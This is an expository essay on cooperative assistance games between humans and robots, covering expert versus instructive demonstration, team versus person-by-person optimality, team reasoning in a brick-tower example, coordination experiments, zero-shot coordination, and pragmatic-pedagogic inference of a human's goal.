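Suppose the human acts as if she were alone. Two staples are worth $2(1-\theta)$ to her, one of each is worth $1$, and two paperclips are worth $2\theta$. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below ½ and two paperclips if it is above ½. She makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly ½, when all three options tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert", and it is the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that makes this assumption and sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ lies between 0 and ½, with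 a mean of ¼, so it makes 90 staples. It responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each.

But if the robot responds like this, the human should no longer act as if she were alone. Her choice now determines the reward from both turns:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | $51$ |
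| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

She should switch from staples to one of each where $92(1-\theta)=51$, at $\theta=41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should switch from one of each to paperclips where $92\theta=51$, at $\theta=51/92$, or about 0.554.

When $\theta=0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were alone. If she does the same with the robot, it makes 90 more staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The robot uses her action to decide what to make with its much larger capacity, but a person who acts as if she were alone considers only the two items she makes herself.

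The robot has no reason to change its rule in response, because after two staples it now infers that $\theta$ is between 0 and 41/92, and the mean is still well below 4/9. The two rules are therefore best responses to each other, and also the best pair overall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that expert demonstration is not always the human's best response to a robot that expects it.

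In this game, the new rule raises the total reward, averaged over all values of $\theta$, only slightly, from 69 to about 69.27. But a robot that knew $\theta$ from the start would raise it only to about 69.28, so the rule achieves nearly all the gain that better communication could provide.

### Demonstrations for a navigating robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching also helps in a larger problem, where nobody could work out the best policies by hand. The robot had to navigate a two-dimensional grid in which some areas were more rewarding than others. A simulated human steered it for the first half of the time, and the robot used a standard inverse-reinforcement-learning algorithm to estimate the rewards from this demonstration. The experimenters then moved the robot to a random position and let it steer itself.

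They compared two kinds of demonstration. The expert one maximized reward during the demonstration itself. The instructive one approximated a best response to the learning robot. Let $\phi(\tau)$ record how much of each rewarding feature a path $\tau$ passes through, and let $\phi_\theta$ be the amounts that the robot would expect to see if $\theta$ were true. The instructive demonstrator chose the path that maximized

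$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes paths that would mislead the robot about $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. In an example map with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map, while the instructive demonstrator visited both areas.

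The experiment used 500 random reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features, and tested both kinds of demonstration on each. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true $\theta$. Two secondary measures were the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the distance between the behaviour that each would produce. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three, with F statistics above 962 and p < .0001. An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation, so values this large leave practically no doubt that the difference was real, though they don't show how big it was. On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

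A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't tell apart the many reward functions for which the same path is best.

These results support the claim that a human who knows the robot is learning should not behave like a solitary expert. They are weaker evidence about people, since an algorithm gave the demonstrations. They also don't help to choose between the two readings of the robot, because the robot ran the same kind of learning algorithm in both conditions and never considered a joint plan.

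### Whether the coordinator is only a device

An individualist can accept all of this mathematics. Each half of the best pair is a best response to the other, so an individual maximizer that knew the human's rule would also choose the robot's rule. The coordinator also doesn't exist; *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) calls it "fictitious" and describes it as a tool for explaining the method. The paper points out that the coordinator's calculations use only common information, so each controller could do them for itself.

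This is right about the best pair, but many pairs of mutual best responses are not the best pair. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed, has separate terms for the two. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) describes its subject as groups whose members act in a decentralized way to optimize a shared cost. A joint policy is team optimal if no other joint policy does better:

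$$J(\pi^{H*},\pi^{R*})\ \ge\ J(\pi^H,\pi^R)\quad\text{for every pair }(\pi^H,\pi^R).$$

It is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve it alone:

$$J(\pi^{H*},\pi^{R*})\ge J(\pi^H,\pi^{R*})\ \text{ for every }\pi^H,\qquad J(\pi^{H*},\pi^{R*})\ge J(\pi^{H*},\pi^R)\ \text{ for every }\pi^R.$$

*Team and Person-by-Person Optimality Conditions of Differential Decision Systems* (2013) compares person-by-person optimality to a Nash equilibrium in a game where all players share a single payoff.

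The office-supplies game has a joint policy that is person-by-person optimal but not team optimal. Suppose the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips, and the robot interprets her accordingly. Two paperclips followed by 90 staples are worth $2\theta+90(1-\theta)$, or $90-88\theta$. One of each is still worth 51 in total, so she now switches at 39/88 and 49/88 instead of 41/92 and 51/92. The robot has no reason to change because its interpretation is correct, and she has no reason to change while the robot interprets her this way. But the average total is only about 68.28, because she keeps making the items she values less. They would both do better with the straightforward code, but they would have to switch to it together.

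The loss here is slight, but Mahajan and Mannan note that in general a person-by-person optimal strategy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. But Radner proved that if the cost is a convex and differentiable function of the members' actions, then, under some further technical conditions, a plan that satisfies each member's first-order condition for an optimum is the best plan for the team. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates this theorem and adds that one of its technical conditions is too restrictive for some applications. Roughly speaking, the theorem works because a convex cost has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. A game with discrete codes, like the one with staples and paperclips, doesn't satisfy the convexity condition.

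The coordinator rejects the backward code because it compares that pair of policies with all the others. A search for best responses might keep it. Such a search fixes one player's policy, finds the other's best response, and repeats until nothing changes. In the office-supplies game, it reaches the best pair almost at once if it starts from expert demonstration, but if it starts from the backward code, it stays there.

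The result that the robot's belief is enough also depends on choosing both policies together. Nayyar and colleagues explain why such results can't be derived by fixing the other members' strategies arbitrarily and optimizing the remaining one. If another member's strategy used the whole shared history, this member might need the whole history to predict it. In the kitchen, if the human chose her ingredient according to what the robot did three steps earlier, a best-responding robot would have to remember those steps, even if they had no bearing on $\theta$. The best pair of policies doesn't need this kind of dependence on history. Nayyar and colleagues say the member-by-member method takes an individual's viewpoint, and contrast it with a "designer's" method that takes the viewpoint of the "collective team".

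This is evidence for the team reading of the calculation, but less clearly evidence about the robot, because Marschak and Radner's concept of a "team" requires less than Bacharach's. Hager and Durrant-Whyte (1986), in *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination*, describe it as a group in which each member maximizes the team's utility regardless of personal loss, a quantity the theory doesn't define. They call such a team "altruistic", and as Gold and Sugden insist, an altruist can reason as an individual.

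Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that whether people are acting jointly depends on the reasoning that produced their actions. They discuss a game in which two people meet over a valuable resource and each can demand all of it ("hawk") or offer to share and back down if challenged ("dove"). If one person always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, each responds optimally to the other and both know it, yet nobody would say that they are acting together. Mutual best responses are therefore not enough for joint action. Gold and Sugden's test favours viewing a robot that searches over joint policies as a teammate.

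But someone other than the robot may search for the best joint plan. Mahajan and Mannan stress that planning is centralized because someone chooses all the strategies before the system starts running. If engineers solve the coordinator's problem in advance and load only the robot's half of the plan onto it, the engineers reasoned about the pair and the robot looks up its next action. The team reading is most plausible for a robot that solves the coordinator's problem itself.

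A faster algorithm from 2018 complicates even that case. Without it, the coordinator must consider every possible rule for the human, so it has $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|\mathcal{A}^R|$ choices at each step. In the kitchen, each player can prepare one of three ingredients or nothing, which gives 4² × 4 = 64 choices with two recipes and more than four million with ten. Malik and colleagues observed that most of these rules don't need to be considered. The human knows $\theta$, and a plan for the robot specifies how it would respond to each of her actions. When the algorithm evaluates such a plan, it can therefore calculate her best action directly, which leaves only the robot's four options to search at each step. They proved that the algorithm still finds an optimal policy.

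The algorithm asks what the robot should do, given how the human would respond to each plan it might adopt, and that is an individual's question. It gets the team's answer because maximizing over the robot's plans, with her best reply to each, is the same as maximizing over pairs:

$$\max_{\pi^R}\Big(\max_{\pi^H}J(\pi^H,\pi^R)\Big)=\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}J(\pi^H,\pi^R).$$

Malik and colleagues' method implies that an individual reasoner can find the best joint policy if it can assume that the human will respond optimally to whatever plan it adopts, though they don't draw this conclusion about individual and team reasoning themselves. To respond optimally, the human has to know the plan.

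### What the optimum takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum requires perfect coordination before the human sees $\theta$. In their conclusion, they add that the centralized calculation assumes that one can program both actors to follow a set policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the human's half of the solution might still help in training people to be better teachers.

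How much the players lose when the human departs from the plan depends on what she does instead. In the office-supplies game, the robot's part of the best joint plan is also its best response to someone who acts as if she were alone. If she has never thought about teaching, the players get 69 instead of 69.27, and the robot could not have done better. But if she follows the backward code and the robot interprets her straightforwardly, the average falls to about 23.9. A robot that ignored her and made 50 of each would do more than twice as well.

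Several plans may also tie for best, so even two perfect solvers could return different ones. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) calculates the possible loss in a class of symmetric games. If two players choose at random among $r$ equally good ways to coordinate, their expected payoff can fall to as little as $1/r$ of what they would get by agreeing on one.

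Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the coordination problem an important subject for future work and define it as the problem of how "two independent actors arrive at policies that are mutual best responses". This definition is closer to the individual reading than their coordinator is. It is also too weak, because the backward code is a pair of mutual best responses too.

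## How two agents with one payoff settle on the same plan

In the office-supplies game, the players kept using the backward code because neither could abandon it alone. Robots that work alongside people can get stuck in the same way. In *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning*, the philosopher Raul Hakli (2016) proposes that such robots use team reasoning to avoid this. His main example is small enough to compare team reasoning with the individualist alternatives.

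### A human and a robot build a tower

A human and a robot want to build a tower of bricks. Both can reach every brick, and at each turn each of them either takes the next brick or waits. Hakli first supposes that each also wants to save its own effort, which gives these payoffs, with the human's first:

| | Robot: take | Robot: wait |
|---|---|---|
| Human: take | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| Human: wait | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

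Waiting is better for each player whatever the other does. A player who waits gets 4 instead of 0 if the other takes the brick, and 2 instead of 1 if the other waits. So both wait, and the tower doesn't get built.

Now suppose the two agree to judge outcomes by what is best for the pair. The human is closer to the brick, so it is best if she takes it. Both players now receive the same payoff:

| | Robot: take | Robot: wait |
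|---|---|---|
| Human: take | 0 | 4 |
| Human: wait | 3 | 2 |

This has the payoff structure of an assistance game in which the robot already knows the goal. It has two equilibria, worth 4 and 3, and in each, one player takes the brick while the other waits. Each player's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does, so neither can choose by best-response reasoning alone, as in Hi-Lo. A team reasoner compares the four combinations of actions, finds that the payoff is highest, at 4, when the human takes the brick and the robot waits, and does its part in that combination.

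### Planning from the group down

Hakli extends this reasoning from single actions to whole plans. In what he calls I-mode planning, each agent first works out its own contribution to the shared goal, and the agents then adjust their plans until they fit together. His alternative, we-mode planning, starts with the group:

1. The group finds the plan that best achieves its goal, given any plans it has already adopted.
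2. Each member derives its own part from the group's plan.
3. Each member carries out its part, monitors the others, adjusts to changes and helps if necessary.

The third step matters because people don't always do their part on schedule. Suppose the original plan has the robot wait while the human places a block, but she takes longer than expected. If the robot replans for the pair, it may find that holding the tower steady for her is better than waiting, even without a separate rule to be helpful.

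The members can each search for the best group plan separately and expect to find the same one if they consider the same set of plans, search it in the same way and rank plans by the same criteria. The criteria can include time and effort, but for a robot that assists elderly people, Hakli prioritizes comfort and movements that people can easily interpret.

There are two ways to apply the method to a human and a robot. They can form a real group and decide together how to choose plans, which requires some means of communication. Or the robot can simulate a group. It ranks plans with a function its programmers supplied and checks whether the human's actions fit the top-ranked plan. If they don't, it finds a new plan that fits what she has done so far and revises the function to predict her better.

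Only the real group clearly fits the team reading. A simulating robot predicts that the human will follow the best group plan and acts on that prediction. An individual maximizer would do the same if it believed that people team reason. This conclusion follows from Hakli's description, though he doesn't draw it.

Both versions also depend on a shared way to rank plans, which the robot in an assistance game lacks at the start. Hakli suggests that a robot could learn the ranking from the human's systematic departures from the plan, but leaves this to future work. He calls the whole method a sketch, and its expected benefits, such as less need for communication, were untested when he proposed it.

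### Individual reasoners and the same brick

An individual maximizer's simplest forecast is that its partner will choose at random. The human would then expect a shared payoff of 2 from taking the brick (the average of 0 and 4) and 2.5 from waiting (the average of 3 and 2). The robot would expect 1.5 from taking it and 3 from waiting, so both wait and get 2.

Level-k theory, a model of how people reason in games, builds on this forecast. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players best-respond to level 0, level-2 players best-respond to level 1, and so on. In the tower game, level-1 players wait. Level-2 players expect their partner to wait, so they both reach for the brick and get 0. At level 3 both wait again. More steps of reasoning don't help two players at the same level, because they always make the same choice and the game requires different ones.

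Players at different levels can do better. If the human is at level 2 and the robot at level 1, she takes the brick, it waits, and they get 4. If their levels are reversed, they get 3. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) models players who weigh the benefits of further reasoning against the effort it takes. It predicts that in some standard games, players are more likely to coordinate if they think their cognitive abilities differ. A human and a robot might well think so, but different levels don't guarantee coordination in the tower game, because a player at level 1 and a player at level 3 both wait.

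The agents can also forecast each other's choices without using levels. The human should take the brick if she thinks the robot is less than 40 per cent likely to take it, and the robot should take it if it thinks she is less than 20 per cent likely to. If each thinks the other is 30 per cent likely to take it, she takes it and the robot waits. They get 4, although both forecasts were wrong.

Gold and Colman describe two other proposals that can be applied to the same payoffs. In social projection theory, people expect others to choose as they do. This works in Hi-Lo, where both players should make the same choice, but here it leads both to wait. A player who uses "strong Stackelberg reasoning" chooses as if the partner could foresee her choice and respond to it. If the human takes the brick, the robot's best response is to wait, for a payoff of 4. If she waits, its best response is to take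 the brick, for a payoff of 3. So she takes it, and the same reasoning leads the robot to wait.

| How the players reason | Human | Robot | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at level 1 | waits | waits | 2 |
| Both at level 2 | takes | takes | 0 |
| Human at level 2, robot at level 1 | takes | waits | 4 |
| Human at level 1, robot at level 2 | waits | takes | 3 |
| Social projection | waits | waits | 2 |
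| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | takes | waits | 4 |
| Team reasoning | takes | waits | 4 |

When a common-payoff game has a single best combination of choices, Stackelberg reasoning finds it, for the same reason that Malik and colleagues' algorithm finds the best joint policy. If the partner does move second, this is ordinary individual reasoning. If the players move at the same time, neither can respond to the other, and Gold and Colman describe the assumption that the partner moves second as a heuristic that players need not believe. A robot that waits for the human to take the brick could therefore be either a team reasoner or an individual using this heuristic.

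### Principles, conventions and intentions

Harsanyi and Selten's axiom, the payoff-dominance principle, also selects the outcome worth 4. Harsanyi gave up the axiom because of an argument by Robert Aumann about a different game, the Stag Hunt. In Aumann's version, two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together and 7 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. If they agree beforehand to hunt the stag, each wants the other to keep the agreement even if he plans to break it himself, because a hunter who goes after hares gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and only 7 if he doesn't. So neither hunter can infer from the agreement what the other intends to do.

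Aumann's argument doesn't carry over to the tower game. The human wants the robot to wait only if she is going to take the brick; otherwise, she wants the robot to take it. So when she announces "I'll take it", she has no reason to mislead the robot, and the robot has good reason to wait. The same holds whenever players share a payoff, so Harsanyi's reason for giving up the principle doesn't apply to assistance games. A designer could build the principle into a robot, and in common-payoff games it would select the same best combination as team reasoning, but the principle would still be stipulated.

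Conventions give an individual reasoner evidence about its partner. If the human has taken the nearest brick in every previous game, the robot can reasonably expect her to take it again. But the players could equally have got used to the robot taking every brick, and then each player's best response to the other would keep their payoff at 3. Under simple team reasoning, they should switch. Gold and Colman explain that in Sugden's later work, a convention can count as a team-reasoning solution even if it isn't the best one, as long as everyone gets more than they could guarantee themselves. Each player in the tower game can guarantee 2 by waiting, so the convention worth 3 would qualify.

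Conventions take time to develop, and strangers often choose whichever option stands out. In his talk *Team Reasoning and Group Agency*, Hakli (2016) argues that this would be hard to program because what stands out depends so much on context. One of his examples is two people deciding where to meet in Toulouse.

In the same talk, Hakli answers Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher who thinks individual intentions are enough to solve Hi-Lo. On Ludwig's account, you and I both intend to maximize the group's payoff, only (high, high) maximizes it, and so I choose high. Hakli replies that this works only because the intention already specifies the maximum, which makes choosing high a necessary means to it. People usually intend something they could achieve in several ways, such as meeting for lunch. Choosing the best way then requires a "we" that can select among combinations of actions, because an individual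 can select only her own action.

Hakli adds that agents don't intend to maximize utility functions, which are a theorist's way of modelling their choices. That is less obviously true of a robot whose programmers gave it a reward function to maximize. But Ludwig's argument doesn't quite fit such a robot either. Waiting is necessary for getting 4, but if the human is also going to wait, a robot that maximizes expected reward should take the brick and get 3, so it again has to predict what the human will do.

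### Do people reason as a team?

Hakli assumes that people often already behave as his theory describes, which would make a team-reasoning robot seem familiar and predictable to them. He doesn't want to train people to behave this way. Several experiments bear on his assumption.

In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) had 81 people, mostly undergraduates, play five abstract games for money. The players had separate payoffs and three strategies each. Every game had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. In one game, the equilibrium gave each player £6 and the better outcome gave each £8, but either player could get £9 by switching strategy while the other did not. Between 53 and 86 per cent of participants chose the strategy that led to the better outcome. More than three quarters of them expected their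 partner to do the same, so they knowingly gave up a larger payoff.

The 86 per cent came from the only game in which the team's strategy was also the sole best response to a random partner, as one can check from the payoffs. In each of the other four games, the second most popular strategy was a best response to a random partner. This fits the suggestion in Sugden's 2008 comment on the study, *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, that some participants reasoned as a team and others in levels. Because each game had only one equilibrium, the experiment could not test how people choose between equilibria.

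Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, used common-payoff games, which are closer to the tower problem. In their first experiment, 44 people in Amsterdam played in pairs, and each chose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the two numbers matched, both players won that amount. If they didn't, both lost the larger of the two. Both players do best if they both choose 10, but against a random partner, choosing 10 loses 8 on average, while choosing 2 or 3 loses only 5.2. When paired with each other, 64 per cent of participants chose 10, and 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When a computer picked the partner's number at random, only 14 per cent of the same people chose 10. Most people were evidently not treating their human partner as a random one.

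In a second experiment, participants had to do some arithmetic to find the team's best number, and between 46 and 50 per cent chose it in each of three versions. They also played with a partner whose choice a computer had fixed at that number. Of the 35 people who chose differently in the two conditions, 26 chose a lower number with the human partner, which suggests that some of them were hedging against a mistake. A robot that relied on every partner to team reason would often be wrong, even in games where the partners' interests never conflict.

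Small details of the setting can matter as well. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one strongly supporting team reasoning and the other supporting the rival theory that people reason in levels. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes a typical game from these experiments. Two players win 10 each if they choose the same one of four options, or 9 each if they both choose a fifth. Only hard-to-describe labels distinguish the first four, so players who aim for 10 will usually choose different options, and the best plan is for both to choose the fifth. Large majorities did so in Amsterdam, but in Nottingham people chose all five options about equally often. One possible explanation is that the Amsterdam participants had also been playing games in which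 the odd one out was the natural choice.

In their own experiments, Faillo and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose the best plan for the pair when it gave the players more equal payoffs than the alternatives, and less likely when each alternative, considered separately, looked better for both. The researchers conclude that no single theory is likely to explain how people coordinate. In assistance games, the human and the robot always receive equal payoffs, which should favour team reasoning, but these games can easily contain several attractive plans that are hard to tell apart.

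### Whether rationality can require joining a team

Even if people do reason as a team, we can ask whether they should. Gold and Colman show that choosing the best combination is rational for a player who identifies with the group, but they doubt that rationality can require her to identify with it. Instrumental rationality concerns the best means to an agent's given ends, so we would have to settle whether the player acts as an "I" or as part of a "we" before we could say which choice serves those ends.

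The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should settle whether a person should act as an individual or as part of a group. An individual can see that a group she belongs to could bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could bring about alone, and this seems to give her a reason to act as part of the group. Gold and Colman object that this judges the group by the individual's goals, and that the individual has no special claim to be the judge, even though individuals make the decisions. Strictly speaking, the decision-maker is a person at a particular moment, yet few people think that the goals of the moment should override those of the whole life. One could instead judge from a neutral standpoint, such as the greatest good for everyone, but that would make joining a team a moral question.

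This objection is weaker than usual in an assistance game because the individual and the pair rank every outcome the same way, so both prefer 4 to 3. But the individual's reason for joining the team still depends on her partner. If the robot reasons as a team member and waits while the human also waits, they get 2, whereas they would have got 3 if the robot had taken the brick. So each has reason to join only if the other will, and the circularity in Hi-Lo now arises when they decide whether to reason as a team, before they choose an action.

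A designer can break the robot's half of the circle. Hakli points out that we can build whatever kinds of robots we want, including robots that act in the we-mode. Such a robot doesn't need a reason to identify with the pair, because its designer has made that decision and can justify it by the results it is likely to bring. The human's half remains, since nobody can program her to identify with the robot, and the results that would justify the design depend on whether she does. The designer therefore needs evidence about how people behave with robots, but the experiments above paired people with other people.

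### Ties, and partners who have never met

If two plans tie for best, even a perfect team reasoner can't tell which one to follow. Suppose the brick is exactly halfway between the human and the robot, and the outcome is worth 4 whichever of them takes it. If nothing distinguishes the two players, the best they can do without communicating is for each to take the brick with probability one third, which gives them about 2.67 on average.

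Hakli recommends that the two agents talk to each other or that one of them simply begin. If the human starts to reach for the brick, the robot can rule out the plan in which it takes the brick. If the tied plans begin with the same action, the agents don't have to choose between them until the plans diverge.

AI researchers have studied a version of this problem called zero-shot coordination, in which agents trained separately must cooperate the first time they meet. Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop arbitrary conventions that strangers don't share. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play to prevent this. During training, it randomly relabels the partner's policy in ways that leave the game itself unchanged, and it looks for the joint policy that does best on average:

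$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Relabelling can swap the nine with one another, so a player who pulls one of them matches her partner only one time in nine. The tenth lever always stays the same, and other-play chooses it. The same reasoning favours the 9 in the Amsterdam and Nottingham games.

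Other-play ranks joint policies, as a team reasoner does, but it relies on the designers of both agents agreeing to use it. A human partner hasn't been trained this way and may rely on the labels that the method ignores.

In 2021, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed that several incompatible policies may do equally well by other-play's standard, so two agents trained with it can still fail to coordinate. They added a rule for choosing among such policies. In the same year, Hu and other colleagues introduced off-belief learning. An agent trained with this method interprets its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, such as random play, which prevents the two from developing a private code. *Expected Return Symmetries*, a 2025 paper by Darius Muglich and colleagues, extends other-play to a wider class of relabellings that preserve the reward agents can expect. Agents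 trained on this class coordinated better with partners they hadn't trained with than agents trained only on the symmetries of the game.

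## How the robot interprets what the human does

An agent trained with off-belief learning interprets its partner's moves as if they carried no message. A robot can instead assume that the human chose her action partly to tell it something. The two assumptions may lead the robot to different conclusions about her goal from the same action, even if it starts from the same beliefs.

### A cook who waits

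*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) builds this second assumption into an assistance game. The human is pedagogic, meaning that she chooses actions partly to teach the robot about her goal. The robot is pragmatic, meaning that, unlike a literal robot, it expects her to choose this way and interprets her actions accordingly.

In their example, the human could want either soup or salad. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, and salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on the second turn.

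The literal robot assumes that the human acts as if it already knew the recipe. If she waits, she could still want salad and be leaving the spinach to the robot. The pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to make that clear, so she must want soup. She acts the same way with both robots, but only the pragmatic one makes the soup she wants.

Fisac and colleagues don't assume that she always picks the best action. The probability that she picks $a^H$ is

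$$P(a^H\mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the reward the pair can expect from then on, given the robot's current belief $b$. The number $\beta$ measures how rational she is. At zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she almost always chooses the best action. The robot uses these probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule. But $Q$ depends on how the robot will interpret her action, and the right interpretation depends on $Q$. Fisac and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last step and look for a choice rule and an interpretation that fit each other.

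They tested the method on simulated humans with four possible recipes. The table gives the share of meals that came out right:

| Human's rationality | Human ignores what the robot infers, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both the human and the robot differ between the columns, so the gain comes from her teaching and the robot's interpretation together. The simulated human also behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed, and a real human might not.

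More than one code can work, as in the paperclips-and-staples game. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who asks for a blue or red object by pressing a blue or red button, where the obvious code and its reverse would work equally well. They leave the choice between codes to later research.

### Whether people teach unprompted

People change their behaviour when asked to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016), people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. One goal was in the upper right corner and another in the lower right, so someone heading for the upper one could rule out the lower one early by going up first. For the two goals where the choice of route could help in this way, people who were showing took the more informative route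 an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal. In a second experiment, with coloured tiles that were either safe or costly, people who were teaching even walked in loops over safe tiles to show that these were harmless.

The human in an assistance game is not told to teach, and Kumar and Steyvers (2023) tested a similar case in *Help me help you*. In each of 80 pairs, one person had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to one room, and the other could move a block or pass. The experimenters told them to cooperate but did not tell them to teach. When the first player's opening move brought the goal closer, it also ruled out more of the 48 possible goals than a randomly chosen useful move would have. In one illustration, an informative move left 6 goals open and an equally useful one left 12. The helpers were cautious and passed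 on more than 40 per cent of their first turns. The results support the assumption of a pedagogic human, at least between people, but give less reason to expect that a single move will be enough.

### Two shapes and two blocks

Lazarski and Fisac study a case where one move is enough. A human and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes, and only the human knows which. One block is already standing on top of another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, the robot sees where, and then it places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one costs 1, so both players receive the following:

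| Human's block, then robot's | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

The robot chooses its move with the help of four models, each of which uses the one before it:

1. The solitary human pursues her goal as if she had to place every block herself.
2. The literal robot assumes that it is watching a solitary human.
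3. The pedagogic human predicts how the literal robot will respond to each of her actions, and chooses with that in mind.
4. The pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching a pedagogic human.

Only the pragmatic robot acts in the real world. It simulates the other three in order to interpret what the real human does.

### The literal robot's ceiling

Suppose the human wants the wide shape, and let $b$ be the probability that the robot gives to this before she moves. If she were working alone, she would have to put her next block at the side. If she wanted the tall shape, she could place the two remaining blocks in either order, so she would start with the side half the time. When the literal robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule therefore gives

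$$b'=\frac{b\cdot 1}{b\cdot 1+(1-b)\cdot\frac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b=0.2$, this is 1/3. The robot now expects $2\times\frac13=\frac23$ from placing its block at the side and $2\times\frac23=\frac43$ from placing it on top, so it places the block on top and completes the tall shape.

If she put her own block on top instead, the robot would become certain that she wanted the tall shape, because a solitary human who wanted the wide shape would never do that. It would then complete the tall shape with a block at the side. So the robot builds the wrong shape whatever she does. The same happens whenever $b$ is below 1/3, because $2b/(1+b)$ is then below ½.

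Lazarski and Fisac call $2b/(1+b)$ an inference ceiling, because the robot's belief that the human wants the wide shape can't rise above it, however rational the robot assumes her to be. She is at most twice as likely to place a block at the side if she wants the wide shape as if she doesn't, so the block can at most double the odds. With $b=0.2$, the odds go from 1:4 to 2:4. If she could repeat the signal with the same strength, three such moves would bring the odds to 2:1 in favour of the wide shape, which is why Lazarski and Fisac describe the literal robot as incorrigible only in the short term. But here the structure is finished after one move.

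### How one block can settle the matter

The pedagogic human in the third model expects the literal robot to make occasional mistakes, which are less likely the more they would cost. Lazarski and Fisac set the literal robot's own rationality to 1 in their plots. With that value and $b=0.2$, it places its block at the side with probability 0.34 after she places hers at the side, and on top with probability 0.12 after she places hers on top. The first mistake is more common because the robot is less sure of her goal and has less to lose by it. Her expected rewards are:

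| She wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A solitary human who wanted the tall shape would be indifferent between side and top, but the pedagogic human prefers the top. If she is fully rational, she uses the side only when she wants the wide shape. The pragmatic robot relies on this when it sees a block at the side:

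$$b'=\frac{b\cdot 1}{b\cdot 1+(1-b)\cdot 0}=1.$$

It becomes certain that she wants the wide shape, even from a prior of 0.2, and completes it.

As the payoffs show, the pragmatic robot places its block at the side wherever she places hers. This completes the wide shape if her block is at the side and the tall one if it is on top. In this example, a robot that always used the side, without inferring anything, would therefore do as well as the pragmatic one. The literal robot with $b=0.2$ always places its block where she didn't place hers, so her choice doesn't affect the final shape.

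### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fisac prove that in some games, the pragmatic robot and the pedagogic human form the best joint policy for the whole game, so no further levels of reasoning are needed. This holds under two conditions. First, each of the pedagogic human's best actions must be best for only one goal, so that it identifies that goal. Second, after she takes one of these actions, the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The robot then knows the goal after one action, and the two can go on to earn as much as if it had always known, which is the most any pair of policies can earn.

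For such games, the strategy is about as easy to compute as if the robot already knew the goal. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm also checks whether a game qualifies, and many don't. Each goal needs its own action, so there can't be more goals than human actions. The paperclips-and-staples game fails for this reason, and also because the human sometimes gives up a little reward to signal the goal. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work games in which one action fits several goals.

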